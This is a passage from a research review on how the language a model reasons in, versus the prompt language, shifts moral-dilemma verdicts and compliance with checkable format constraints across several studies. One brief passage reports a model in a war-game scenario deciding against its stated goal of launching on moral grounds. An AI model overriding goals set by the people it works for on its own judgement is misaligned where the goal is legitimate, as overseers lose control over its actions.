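On the English-origin dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of narrators judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the prompt language. The figures for the Chinese-origin dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. The translations probably don't explain the difference, because repeating the English-origin test with Google Translate and eight of the nine models gave shifts of 7.8 and 3.4 points.

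The models generally gave more lenient verdicts when they reasoned in Chinese. Li, Kang and De Bie rated each dilemma on moral concerns such as harm, loyalty and equality, and estimated how strongly each concern influenced a model's verdicts. The concerns ranked in nearly the same order of importance in every language condition, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models' overall severity changed more, so they seem to have applied roughly the same priorities with a different threshold for blame.

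The averages don't show how much the models differed. The reasoning language shifted the verdicts of Baidu's Ernie 4.5 by more than 20 points on the English-origin dilemmas, while neither language shifted Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts by as much as three points.

### Instructions, personas and shorter traces

Almost every model reasoned in Chinese about English stories when told to. Reasoning in English about Chinese stories was harder. Six models did it more than 90% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 did it about three quarters of the time and Ernie far less often.

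Changing the assigned reasoning language shifted verdicts by 10.7 points in the three models that followed the instruction less often, compared with 5.2 points in the six that followed it more often. This is surprising, because if the language of the trace were the whole cause, ignoring the instruction should have made the effect smaller. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, Ernie never reasoned in English when told to. Its traces were presumably in Chinese whether it was told to use English or Chinese, so any difference between its verdicts in those two conditions must come from the instruction itself.

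The obedient models' 5.2 points is therefore a better estimate than the headline 7.2. The prompt language shifted these models' verdicts by 3.5 points, so the reasoning language still had a larger effect, but about 1.5 times as large rather than twice.

The instruction could easily affect moral judgements because it also assigns a persona. It begins, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." In one dilemma, the moderator of an online forum deletes every controversial thread to avoid arguments. The model judged this wrong in the all-English condition but acceptable in the all-Chinese condition, where it mentioned China's emphasis on a clean internet. It might have applied Chinese norms because it was reasoning in Chinese, or because the instruction had told it to be a Chinese speaker.

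Li, Kang and De Bie tried to separate these explanations by testing three models on 30 dilemmas. They dropped the persona and asked for an answer in Chinese that applied the same moral standards as an answer in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the plain English run fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen3 and from 12% to 8% for Claude. Most of the effect remained, so the persona is probably not the main cause, but 30 dilemmas are too few to be confident of this.

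A prefill would avoid the persona entirely. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses only a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" as its prefill. A prefill would have shown how much of the effect remains without any instruction about language, but neither the launch game nor the study of moral dilemmas used one.

The Chinese traces also had about a quarter as many characters as the English ones. Part of this difference comes from the writing system, since a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter. But the models may also have deliberated less in Chinese, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. Length could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of language.

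### The prompt language flips as many verdicts

The formulas compare overall rates, which can hide changes in individual cases. Suppose changing the reasoning language turns ten guilty verdicts into innocent ones and ten innocent verdicts into guilty ones. The share of guilty verdicts stays the same, but 20 people have received a different verdict.

The reasoning language's larger effect relative to the prompt language mostly disappears when individual verdict changes are counted. On the English-origin dilemmas, changing the reasoning language flipped about 18% of verdicts, averaged across the nine models, and so did changing the prompt language. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, changing the reasoning language flipped about 13%, and changing the prompt language flipped about 16%.

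The two counts are compatible because reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts more lenient, while a Chinese prompt changes about as many verdicts but in both directions. A statistical model of the individual verdicts is consistent with this, since the reasoning language significantly affects the overall rate and the prompt language does not. The claim that the reasoning language matters twice as much is therefore true of average severity, but for a user who asks about a single dilemma, the prompt language is at least as likely to change the answer.

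### Similar reasoning can still end in a different verdict

If the reasoning language changes verdicts by changing the arguments in the trace, two traces with the same arguments should lead to the same verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie checked this with 13,017 pairs of responses to the English-origin dilemmas. In each pair, the same model judged the same story in the same prompt language, reasoning once in each language. The verdicts differed in 19.3% of pairs.

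They then measured how similar in meaning the two traces were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar traces, the verdicts still differed in 14.5%, about three quarters of the usual rate of disagreement.

One explanation is that the language affects the verdict directly, after the reasoning is over. Another is that the similarity measure is too coarse, since two traces could differ only in the sentence that decides the verdict and still score as similar. Both may be true. A later section examines how far written reasoning determines the answer.

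When the short explanations were also very similar, the verdicts differed in only 2.9% of pairs. This figure is less informative than it seems, because the requested format puts the explanation after the verdict to justify it. Explanations of opposite verdicts will rarely be alike, so selecting pairs with similar explanations mostly selects pairs whose verdicts already agree.

### Some value judgements hardly move

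*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found that language had very little effect. Giving the test in Russian moved 10 of the 11 models towards values that emphasize personal freedom, but the average shift was only 0.029 on the test's scale. Two of 22 comparisons were statistically significant before correcting for the number of comparisons, and none were afterwards.

An earlier study by the same team found that changing the language mattered more than changing the model. That study used short, one-off questions about attitudes, whereas *GYROval* uses structured scenarios, and the team thinks the extra detail makes answers more stable. Detail can't fully explain the difference, because the launch game and the moral dilemmas were detailed too.

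*GYROval* changed the language of the test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning language. But it also compared runs with reasoning turned on and off, and the models made the same choice in 90% to 97% of cases. Since turning reasoning off changed so few of these answers, changing its language probably wouldn't change many either.

### These are tests of judgement, not of following rules

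None of these experiments measures instruction compliance. There is no correct verdict on the paternity test, and a model breaks no rule whether it condemns the parents or sides with them, so being more lenient when it reasons in Chinese doesn't make it less obedient.

The two-by-two tests also use only English, Chinese and Japanese, which all have a lot of text on the web. They can show that the reasoning language affects a decision, but not what happens when a model has to reason in a language it handles poorly, such as Swahili or Telugu.

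The closest thing to a test of compliance is another version of the launch game, in which Alpha is losing and can win only by launching. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win. Claude Opus 4.6 launched, and so pursued the stated goal, in 90% of runs with an English prompt and 43% with a Japanese one. Touchent changed the language of the whole prompt, so the result can't be attributed to the reasoning language. In one Japanese run, Opus recognized that Alpha would lose without a launch and accepted defeat on moral grounds. It understood the goal and decided against it, rather than losing track of the instruction or being unable to carry it out.

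## Do answers break more constraints when the reasoning is in a lower-resource language?

They might, but the evidence is limited. A direct test would give a model the same prompt twice, have it reason once in English and once in a lower-resource language, and use a program to check both answers against the prompt's constraints. Only one published experiment seems to have done roughly this. It used one small model from early 2025, which met the constraints slightly less often when told to reason in Thai than in English, but the difference could be due to chance. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from models fine-tuned to reason in Greek and from benchmarks that change the language of the prompt.

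### How constraint tests are scored

Most of this evidence uses IFEval or translations of it. IFEval is a set of 541 English prompts that Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each prompt combines a writing task with one or more constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, no commas, or a fixed closing phrase. There are 25 types of constraint. The program checks only whether the final answer meets the constraints, not how well it is written.

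Researchers report both instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual constraints that the answers meet, and prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. If a prompt asks for three paragraphs and no commas, an answer with three paragraphs and one comma scores one out of two at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level. In *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a version of IFEval in 30 languages, prompt-level scores were typically 10 to 20 points lower than instruction-level scores.

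Scoring can also be strict or loose. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks edited copies, for example with the bold markers or the opening line removed, and accepts the answer if any copy passes. For an answer y and a constraint c, Zeng and colleagues' definition comes to

$$E_{\text{loose}}(y,c)=\bigvee_{t\in\mathcal{T}}E(\tau_t(y),c)$$

where each τ is one of the permitted edits, E is 1 if the edited answer meets the constraint and 0 otherwise, and the large symbol means "or". Loose scores ran about 3 to 5 points higher than strict ones, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

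### A small direct test in Thai

Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Typhoon T1*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Thai and English model on about 42,000 English examples of long reasoning and 1,565 examples translated into Thai. They gave it the English IFEval prompts under three conditions: free to choose its reasoning language, told to reason in English, and told to reason in Thai. The table also includes the model's scores on GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems.

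| Reasoning language | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Told to use English | 49.0% | 46.2% |
| Told to use Thai | 44.7% | 48.3% |

The IFEval percentages correspond to 280, 265 and 242 of the 541 prompts, so the model passed 23 fewer prompts when told to use Thai than when told to use English. If the two runs had used separate sets of prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Because they used the same prompts, a paired test would be more sensitive. By that test, the gap would be statistically significant if fewer than about a quarter of the prompts changed between pass and fail from one run to the other, but the paper's main results don't include the number that changed.

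They also don't include how often the model obeyed the instruction about language, and the instruction did more than set the language. The model typically reasoned in English about English prompts anyway, yet telling it to do so lowered its arithmetic score by 14 points. On a coding test, its score fell from 67.9% to zero whether it was told to use English or Thai. Comparing these two conditions removes the disruption only if both instructions were equally disruptive. The model did slightly better at arithmetic when told to use Thai, so the IFEval result doesn't reflect a general penalty for Thai.

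Training the model to reason had a much larger effect. The starting model scored 69.3% on IFEval, and a version trained only on English reasoning scored 49.5%. This loss of about 20 points occurred without any Thai reasoning data, while the difference between the Thai and English instructions was four points.

Papers on models trained to reason in languages other than English often don't test instruction following. In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish and tested them on mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Jinnai tested a Japanese-reasoning model on coding, mathematics, science and culture. *MET* (2026) came closer to the right design by using a prefill to make Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language without changing the prompt or answer language. Performance fell by about two points,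 but the task was moral reasoning, which has no constraints for a program to check.

### Greek-reasoning models that skip the answer line

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) counted failures to follow a format, although they didn't design their study to test constraints. They fine-tuned four open-weight models to reason in the language of the question, then tested them on 5,156 Greek questions about mathematics, common sense and logic. They instructed the models to state each answer on a final line with fixed wording, so every prompt contained one verifiable constraint.

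The original models never reasoned in Greek alone. Qwen's traces were mostly a mixture of English and Greek. After fine-tuning, all four models reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of the Greek questions. The table gives the percentage of answers without the required line, with the three subjects weighted by their number of questions.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.2% | 24.1% |
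| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| NemotronH-30B-A3B | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Three of the four models skipped the line much more often after learning to reason in Greek. GPT-OSS skipped it in 70% of answers until Kirouane and Petrocheilos added a few examples that showed how to end an answer. NemotronH did no worse overall, but its failure rate fell on mathematics and common sense and rose from 6.6% to 39.9% on logic.

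Skipping the required line can also make a model look worse at the task. The Qwen model's accuracy on Greek mathematics fell from 92.9% to 83.3% after fine-tuning, but among answers that included the line, accuracy was 96.0% before and 95.8% after. The model may have skipped the line more often on harder questions, which would make the second comparison look better than it should. Still, much of the apparent loss of mathematical ability was probably a failure to follow the required format.

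These results are limited evidence about lower-resource languages, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe Greek as mid-resource and tested only one kind of constraint. A model that omits a required closing line could still write the right number of paragraphs or avoid a forbidden word.

### Is Greek to blame, or the training?

Fine-tuning changed both the language of the traces and the model's weights, so the table can't separate their effects, but an English control helps. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave the fine-tuned Qwen model the English originals of 1,100 of the Greek arithmetic problems. It reasoned in English on all of them and skipped the line about 3% of the time, compared with 18.2% on the Greek mathematics questions. The original model had skipped it on 3.3% of those questions.

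Only the fine-tuned model working in Greek often broke the format. It followed the format in English, and the original model followed it when asked in Greek. But the English control changed the language of the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer together, so it doesn't show that the trace's language caused the failures.

During a later round of tests, a default setting accidentally turned off the reasoning trace, so the fine-tuned Qwen model answered directly. It skipped the line only 1.1% of the time. Writing a trace first seems to have caused most of this model's failures, though an English trace might have caused them too.

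The best evidence that Greek reasoning alone doesn't cause the problem comes from repeating the training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one version of the Qwen model three times with the same data and settings but a different random seed, which changes the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. All three models reasoned in Greek, but they skipped the required line on 10%, 41% and 3% of a 1,000-question test. If Greek reasoning alone made a model lose track of the format, the third model should have skipped the line more often.

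Reinforcement learning results support the same conclusion. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the released Qwen model with rewards for answering correctly, including the required line, and finishing within the length limit. The model then skipped the line 2.5% of the time, down from 24.1%, while 98.2% of its traces stayed in Greek. A control model trained with random rewards still skipped the line 22.1% of the time, so the extra training steps alone didn't fix the problem. The experiment used one model and one run per reward, and it rewarded the same constraint that it tested. It shows that a model can reason in Greek and follow this rule, but it is weak evidence about other rules.

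Training is therefore the more likely cause, although it reduced compliance mainly when the model worked in Greek. The study did not include a model fine-tuned in the same way on English traces alone. Such a model could also have lost compliance, since the Thai team's English-only model lost 20 points on IFEval.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran one comparison in which only the language of the trace changed, with the same questions and the same answer language. Accuracy differed by 1.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant. An earlier comparison had shown a gap of 17.5 points in favour of English, but the English questions were easier. The controlled comparison would have been the best test of whether the language of the trace affects format compliance, but they report only accuracy for it.

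### Leaked answers and "think in English"

The fine-tuned models had two other problems with following the expected form. One was that the answer sometimes leaked into the reasoning trace instead of staying in the part meant for the user. This happened in 3.5% of the fine-tuned Qwen model's responses to Greek questions, and the same reinforcement learning reduced the rate to zero. The original Qwen model's rate was higher, at 15.6%, but it was measured on English questions, so the difference doesn't show that fine-tuning helped. Among the other fine-tuned models, the rate ranged from zero for NemotronH to 10.3% for GPT-OSS.

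The models also became worse at following instructions about which language to reason in. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, the original Qwen model always did. The fine-tuned version did so in 44.8% of cases and GPT-OSS in 62.5%, while the two Nemotron models never did. All four followed the reverse instruction, to reason in Greek about an English question, much more often, in 84% to 93% of cases. Adding a reward for obeying such instructions made the fine-tuned Qwen model reason in English about Greek questions in only 53.9% of cases when told to.

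An earlier version of the Qwen model, trained to reason only in Greek, ignored the instruction to use English on all 1,000 questions. It still reasoned in English when the question was in English, so it hadn't lost the ability. Training on matched pairs of Greek and English examples restored some control in two of the four models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos have no explanation for why the Nemotron models remained unresponsive despite the same training data and method.

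### Prompts in lower-resource languages

There is much more evidence about the prompt language. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) translated IFEval into 14 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Sanskrit. Native speakers checked the translations, leaving 321 prompts that were sound in every language. Across 22 models, the average prompt-level score under loose scoring was 82.1% in English and 54.7% in the other languages.

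That average includes many small models, and the gap is much narrower for the strongest ones.

| Model | English | Average of 14 Indic languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 38.2% |

Even Gemini 3 Pro did worse in all of these languages than in English, with scores ranging from 86.0% in Odia to 93.2% in Punjabi. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further.

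Compliance varied greatly with the type of constraint. Models generally did well on structural rules, such as writing a set number of bullet points, though they came close to their English performance only in better-resourced languages such as Hindi. They were also good at avoiding a forbidden word, but much worse at including a required one. Models also struggled when a prompt in an Indic language asked for an answer in English. They often replied in the language of the prompt, or replied in English but ignored a rule about capital letters.

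Some of the gap comes from translation. IFEval's constraints suit English, and a literal translation can make them absurd or impossible. Chinese has no capital letters, for instance. One IFEval prompt asks for a haiku that includes both "mom" and "mother", and the translation software that Jayakumar and colleagues used turned both into the same Hindi word. Benchmark builders now adapt such constraints. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a Russian version that counts Cyrillic letters instead of Latin ones.

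Zeng and colleagues tested how much translation quality affects scores. In five languages, including Arabic and Yoruba, they compared plain machine translations with versions that people had checked and adapted. The machine-translated prompts understated accuracy by 7% to 22%. Even with adapted prompts, models scored about 75% to 85% in high-resource languages such as German and 50% to 60% in Yoruba and Nepali, so bad translation doesn't explain the whole gap. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

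Results from a second set of prompts in *IndicIFEval* are a reason not to read these scores too literally. Jayakumar and colleagues generated this set from original texts in each language instead of translating it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 62.6%, although Gemini had led by more than 50 points on the translated prompts. The second set covers only six types of constraint, mostly about keywords and length, and has no English version for comparison. Still, such a large change suggests that the choice of prompts and checks can affect scores as much as the language does.

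IFEval has other multilingual versions. Jayakumar and colleagues describe M-IFEval, which covers French, Japanese and Spanish and includes rules tied to a writing system, such as avoiding the Japanese katakana script. CL-IFEval covers five languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, and MaXIFE covers 23. These benchmarks all vary the language of the prompt, but none isolates the language of the reasoning. A model that receives a Telugu prompt and reasons in English could fail because it misread the prompt or struggled to write the answer in Telugu.

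### Reasoning helped Qwen3 with Indic prompts, probably in English

Jayakumar and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Turning it on raised scores by about 5 to 8 points and, in all but the smallest model, clearly narrowed the gap between English and the Indic languages.

Jayakumar and colleagues don't report which language the traces were in, but they were probably in English. Dobler and colleagues found that Qwen3 models that have already learned to reason rarely do so in languages such as Bengali or Telugu, and *MET* found that Qwen3-4B reasoned in the language of the prompt less than 1% of the time. The gain in compliance therefore probably shows that an English trace helps a model follow constraints in a prompt written in another language. Whether a trace in a lower-resource language such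 as Telugu would help as much is unknown.

Thinking mode had the opposite effect on the original English prompts. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered their prompt-level scores by 0.55 to 3.52 points. The two studies used different prompts and scoring rules, so the comparison is inexact. The effects may differ because an English trace lets the model work out what a Telugu prompt requires, a step that an English prompt doesn't need.

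The average losses are small, but thinking changed the result on many individual prompts. For Qwen3-14B, it changed the overall score by about half a point, yet 10.2% of prompts switched between pass and fail. With thinking, 4.8% of all prompts went from fail to pass and 5.4% went from pass to fail. Across the five Qwen3 models, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched.

Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by whether thinking raised or lowered compliance. Those it helped mostly require keeping track of the whole answer, such as writing a set number of words or using a letter a set number of times. Those it hurt require exact wording or form, such as using no commas, ending with a fixed phrase, or replying in a particular language. Across the Qwen3 models, compliance rose by 5.3 points for the whole-answer constraints and fell by 8.5 points for the exact ones. The same split appeared in four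 Hunyuan models from Tencent. This is better evidence than the Qwen3 results alone, because Senthil Kumar had used the Qwen3 results to define the groups.

Part of the loss came from longer answers, which give a model more chances to break a constraint. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss on exact constraints shrank to about 2 points. That comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the effect.

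The closing line required in the Greek study is an exact constraint. Writing a long reasoning trace could make a model more likely to omit such a line in any language, which is another reason not to attribute the omissions to Greek.

An answer can break a constraint even when the reasoning trace is about that constraint. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking model to score how closely each trace related to the constraint. For whole-answer constraints, the score had almost no correlation with success (0.02). The 39 cases where thinking broke such a constraint had the most relevant traces on average. The search-ranking model measures topic rather than quality of reasoning, so the reasoning in these traces could have been poor.

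Some of the effect of thinking mode also seems to arise before the trace begins. Senthil Kumar recorded a model's internal activity while it read a prompt in the mode that later passed, then copied parts of that activity into a run in the mode that failed. At least one such copy repaired 52% of the failures on exact constraints and 31% of those on whole-answer constraints. In experiments on reasoning language, an instruction in the prompt to "think in Thai" could also change the answer before the model writes any Thai. A prefill avoids this problem because it comes after the prompt.

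### The missing experiment

The missing test is fairly simple. A team would keep IFEval's prompts unchanged and prefill the start of every trace in either English or a lower-resource language such as Swahili, using openings that mean the same thing. A program would check the answers, and the team would report the language of every trace, including those that drifted back into English.

After reasoning in Swahili, a model might answer an English prompt in Swahili. That is a compliance failure in itself, but it would also break rules about English words and could make every other constraint look harder to follow. Reporting each type of constraint separately would show whether the model also breaks constraints that don't depend on the answer language. It would also reveal opposite effects that cancel out in the average, as they largely did for Qwen3-14B.

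Length limits could bias the result too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models they used. A limit that is more than enough for English could cut off a Greek trace before the model reaches its answer, and the checker would then record broken constraints unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

The number of prompts depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a model meets all the constraints in 85% of prompts when it reasons in English and 80% when it reasons in Swahili. With separate prompts for each condition, the number needed per condition is

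$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.85(0.15)+0.80(0.20)\big]}{(0.85-0.80)^2}\approx 900$$

where 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. IFEval has only 541 prompts.

Using the same prompts in both conditions makes the test more efficient, because only prompts that change between pass and fail carry information about the difference. If a share f of them change, the number needed is roughly

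$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,f}{(0.05)^2}$$

If 10% to 20% of prompts changed, as Senthil Kumar found when turning thinking on and off, the comparison would need about 310 to 630 prompts. IFEval would be large enough if no more than about 17% changed, and the 321 parallel prompts in *IndicIFEval* would be enough if about 10% did. Changing the reasoning language could change more prompts than that, especially in small models. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 2,900 prompts even if only 15% changed.

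Testing only English prompts would leave out the most common real case, a user who writes in a lower-resource language. Adding translated prompts would allow a two-by-two design like the one in the moral dilemma study. Suitable translations already exist. *IndicIFEval* covers Telugu and Bengali, and *Typhoon 2* (2024) introduced a hand-corrected Thai version of IFEval.

The test would also need several models. Fine-tuned models would each need several training runs, since the three Greek runs differed by 38 points when only the seed changed. Existing open-weight models could be tested with a prefill, which requires no training, and a few thousand short answers per model would cover several languages.

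## Why might reasoning in a lower-resource language weaken compliance?

A model reasoning in a lower-resource language may comply less because it reasons less well in that language, misreads the prompt, checks its work less often, or writes traces so long that they use up the token limit or draw attention away from the instructions. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy on mathematics problems, and the studies that measure compliance with constraints mostly use English, so each explanation's link to compliance is partly inferred.

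### Weaker reasoning

Models solve fewer problems when they reason in a lower-resource language, even if the prompt stays the same. Tam and colleagues translated the 500 problems of MATH-500 into seven languages and gave each problem to four open-weight models twice, once with an English prefill and once with a prefill in the language of the problem. The table gives average accuracy across the four models.

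| Problem language | English prefill | Prefill in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Russian | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| Korean | 83.7% | 75.4% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| Japanese | 84.9% | 66.3% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% |

The large losses in Spanish and Japanese come mostly from the two smallest models. QwQ-32B's accuracy changed by 3 points or less in the five better-resourced languages, but fell by 12 points in Swahili and 19 in Telugu. The loss also depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, average accuracy in Swahili fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, less than half the drop on MATH-500.

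A bigger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape et al., 2025) compared four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the same 800,000 reasoning traces. On AIME problems in nine languages other than English, the larger models did better when they reasoned in English. When they reasoned in the language of the problem, even the 32B model did no better in any of the nine languages than the 7B model did in English. Accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every size.

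Pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, made more difference. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same 20,000 English traces. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had extra pretraining on mathematics in English and Chinese. It did slightly better on MATH-500 than the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B when reasoning in English about problems in other languages (81.4% against 80.4%), but much worse when reasoning in the language of the problem (12.6% against 32.3%). Even in Chinese, it scored only 39.8%, against 76.2% for the ordinary model. Qwen3-8B, whose pretraining covered 119 languages, averaged 62.0% when reasoning in the language of the problem. It is also newer and slightly larger, so language coverage may not explain all of its lead.

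Weaker reasoning should mainly affect constraints that the model has to work out, such as using a letter a set number of times. Senthil Kumar found that thinking mode helps with these whole-answer constraints. A rule such as "use no commas" requires almost no reasoning, so a poor trace should have little effect on compliance. Barua and colleagues also found that the gap between English and other reasoning languages is widest on tasks that need long chains of reasoning, and that it sometimes reverses on other tasks. Most IFEval prompts need relatively little reasoning, which would fit the small difference between Thai and English reasoning in the Typhoon T1 experiment.

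Some reasoning traces fail in a way that would prevent compliance with almost any instruction. Barua and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify a 70B model's wrong answers on AIME. Failures to generate proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of errors when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the problem. A model that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit can't write a required closing line.

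Mofakhami and colleagues argue that models ignore instructions to reason in lower-resource languages because they can't sustain reasoning in them, not because they are bad at following instructions. They cite the gap between compliance in the answer and compliance in the reasoning trace. This is plausible for Telugu, but it can't explain every case, since banning "Okay" as the first word was enough to make Qwen3-32B write far more Spanish.

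### Misreading the prompt

A model that reasons in English about a Swahili prompt has to understand the Swahili first. Kang and colleagues divided this process into understanding the prompt, reasoning in English, and generating the answer in the user's language. They estimated how much each stage contributes to the performance gap between a language and the model's best language, usually English.

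To remove misunderstandings, they put a correct English translation of the problem at the start of the trace. To remove errors in generating the answer, they took the answer from the trace instead of from the final response. They ran the model with neither change, with each one separately and with both. Let S with subscript 0 be the accuracy with neither change, and U, G and UG the accuracies with the translation, with the answer taken from the trace, and with both. The contribution of understanding is then

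$$\phi_U=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(S_U-S_0)+(S_{UG}-S_G)\Big]$$

This averages the benefit of the translation over the two ways of extracting the answer. A corresponding formula gives generation's contribution, and Kang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to reasoning.

On the easiest level of *PolyMath*, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. The translation alone raised the Swahili score to 88.0%. Taking the answer from the trace raised it to only 31.7%, and both changes together raised it to 90.1%. The contribution of understanding is therefore

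$$\phi_U=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(88.0-29.3)+(90.1-31.7)\Big]\approx 58.6$$

which is 87% of the gap. Generation accounts for about 3% and reasoning for the remaining 10%. In Telugu, where the gap was 26.6 points, the same calculation gives 68% for understanding and 27% for reasoning. Larger models misread less. Qwen3-14B scored 73.3% in Swahili without any help, although the translation still raised this to 92.0%.

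These results explain why the prompt language matters but show little about the effect of the reasoning language. The traces were mostly in English throughout, so the share attributed to reasoning doesn't measure the loss from reasoning in Swahili.

Barua and colleagues' results show how much accuracy a model can lose by reasoning in a lower-resource language. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 94.6% of MATH-500 in English. With the problems in Telugu, it solved 90.2% when it reasoned in English and 30.0% when it reasoned in Telugu. Changing the prompt language therefore lowered accuracy by 4 points, and changing the reasoning language lowered it by another 60. In Swahili, the losses were 23 and 50 points. The losses from changing the reasoning language are probably too high as general estimates, because this model's fine-tuning included only English traces. The answer language also varied,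 since the model had to write its solution in English whenever it reasoned in English.

A model can break a constraint because it misread the prompt. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B writes in its trace that a Swahili problem is confusing, then ignores the condition that one of the oranges is bad. It could overlook a word limit in the same way. But if this explanation is right, the reasoning language should have no effect when the prompt is in English, because there is nothing to mistranslate.

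With a Swahili prompt, reasoning in Swahili might help, since the model wouldn't have to translate. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini review the grade-school problems that QwQ-32B got wrong when reasoning in English. GPT-4o mini attributed 77% of the errors in low-resource languages to mistranslation, compared with 30% in high-resource ones. These figures depend on its judgement that the errors wouldn't have happened without translation. Models still generally solved more problems when they reasoned in English, so avoiding translation wasn't enough to make up for weaker reasoning.

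### Fewer checks

Models seem to check their work less when they reason in languages other than English, and a model that doesn't count its paragraphs is less likely to notice that it has written four instead of the three requested. Saji and colleagues counted four behaviors in QwQ-32B's reasoning traces: setting subgoals, verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach and working backwards from the goal. All four were more frequent when the model reasoned in English than when it reasoned in the language of the question.

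Tam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave an 8-billion-parameter model the English version of MATH-500 and changed only the prefill. The table shows the average number of steps of each kind per trace.

| Prefill language | Verification | Subgoals | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8.45 | 3.26 | 0.65 |
| English | 7.27 | 2.73 | 0.76 |
| Russian | 5.34 | 2.84 | 0.84 |
| Swahili | 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.23 |
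| Telugu | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 0.34 | 1.81 | 0.18 |

Reasoning traces in Spanish have the fewest verification steps, so the amount of training text can't be the only cause. The counts also depend on the method. When Tam and colleagues had a language model count the steps without first splitting the trace into segments, the Swahili verification count rose to 4.07, more than half the English figure of 6.90.

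The traces may not have been in the intended language either. In a separate test of the same model with English problems, a Japanese prefill led to a Chinese trace about 75% of the time. Tam and colleagues don't report this breakdown for Swahili or Telugu, so the low counts for those languages could be partly due to traces that switched to another language.

It's also unclear that more checking would help. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) measured 16 features of reasoning traces from four small models and estimated how each relates to accuracy. On grade-school problems, a larger share of self-checking steps was associated with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. The number of steps had little association with accuracy in any language. The result for Swahili and Telugu may arise because models check more when they are already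 confused, or because their checks in these languages are unreliable and sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one. The data are correlational and can't distinguish between these explanations.

A model may comply less when it reasons in a lower-resource language because it checks its answers less reliably. In an experiment with English instructions, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had models review their answers against the constraints and revise them if necessary. This raised the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7% to 74.3% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 31.6% to 26.6%. Checking helped only when the model was good enough at it, and a model that is competent in English could perform more like the weaker one when it reasons in Telugu.

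If missing checks are the cause, models should break more rules in lower-resource languages even when they solve the task. However, the models in these studies mostly checked their mathematics. None of the three comparisons counted how often a model checked its answer against a format rule, which is the most relevant measure for compliance.

### Running out of tokens

Developers and researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may generate. Greek needs more than twice as many tokens per word as English, so a limit that is ample for English can cut off a Greek trace before the answer. The model then fails the task and most of the constraints. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore recommend comparing languages by the number of words in the trace as well as tokens.

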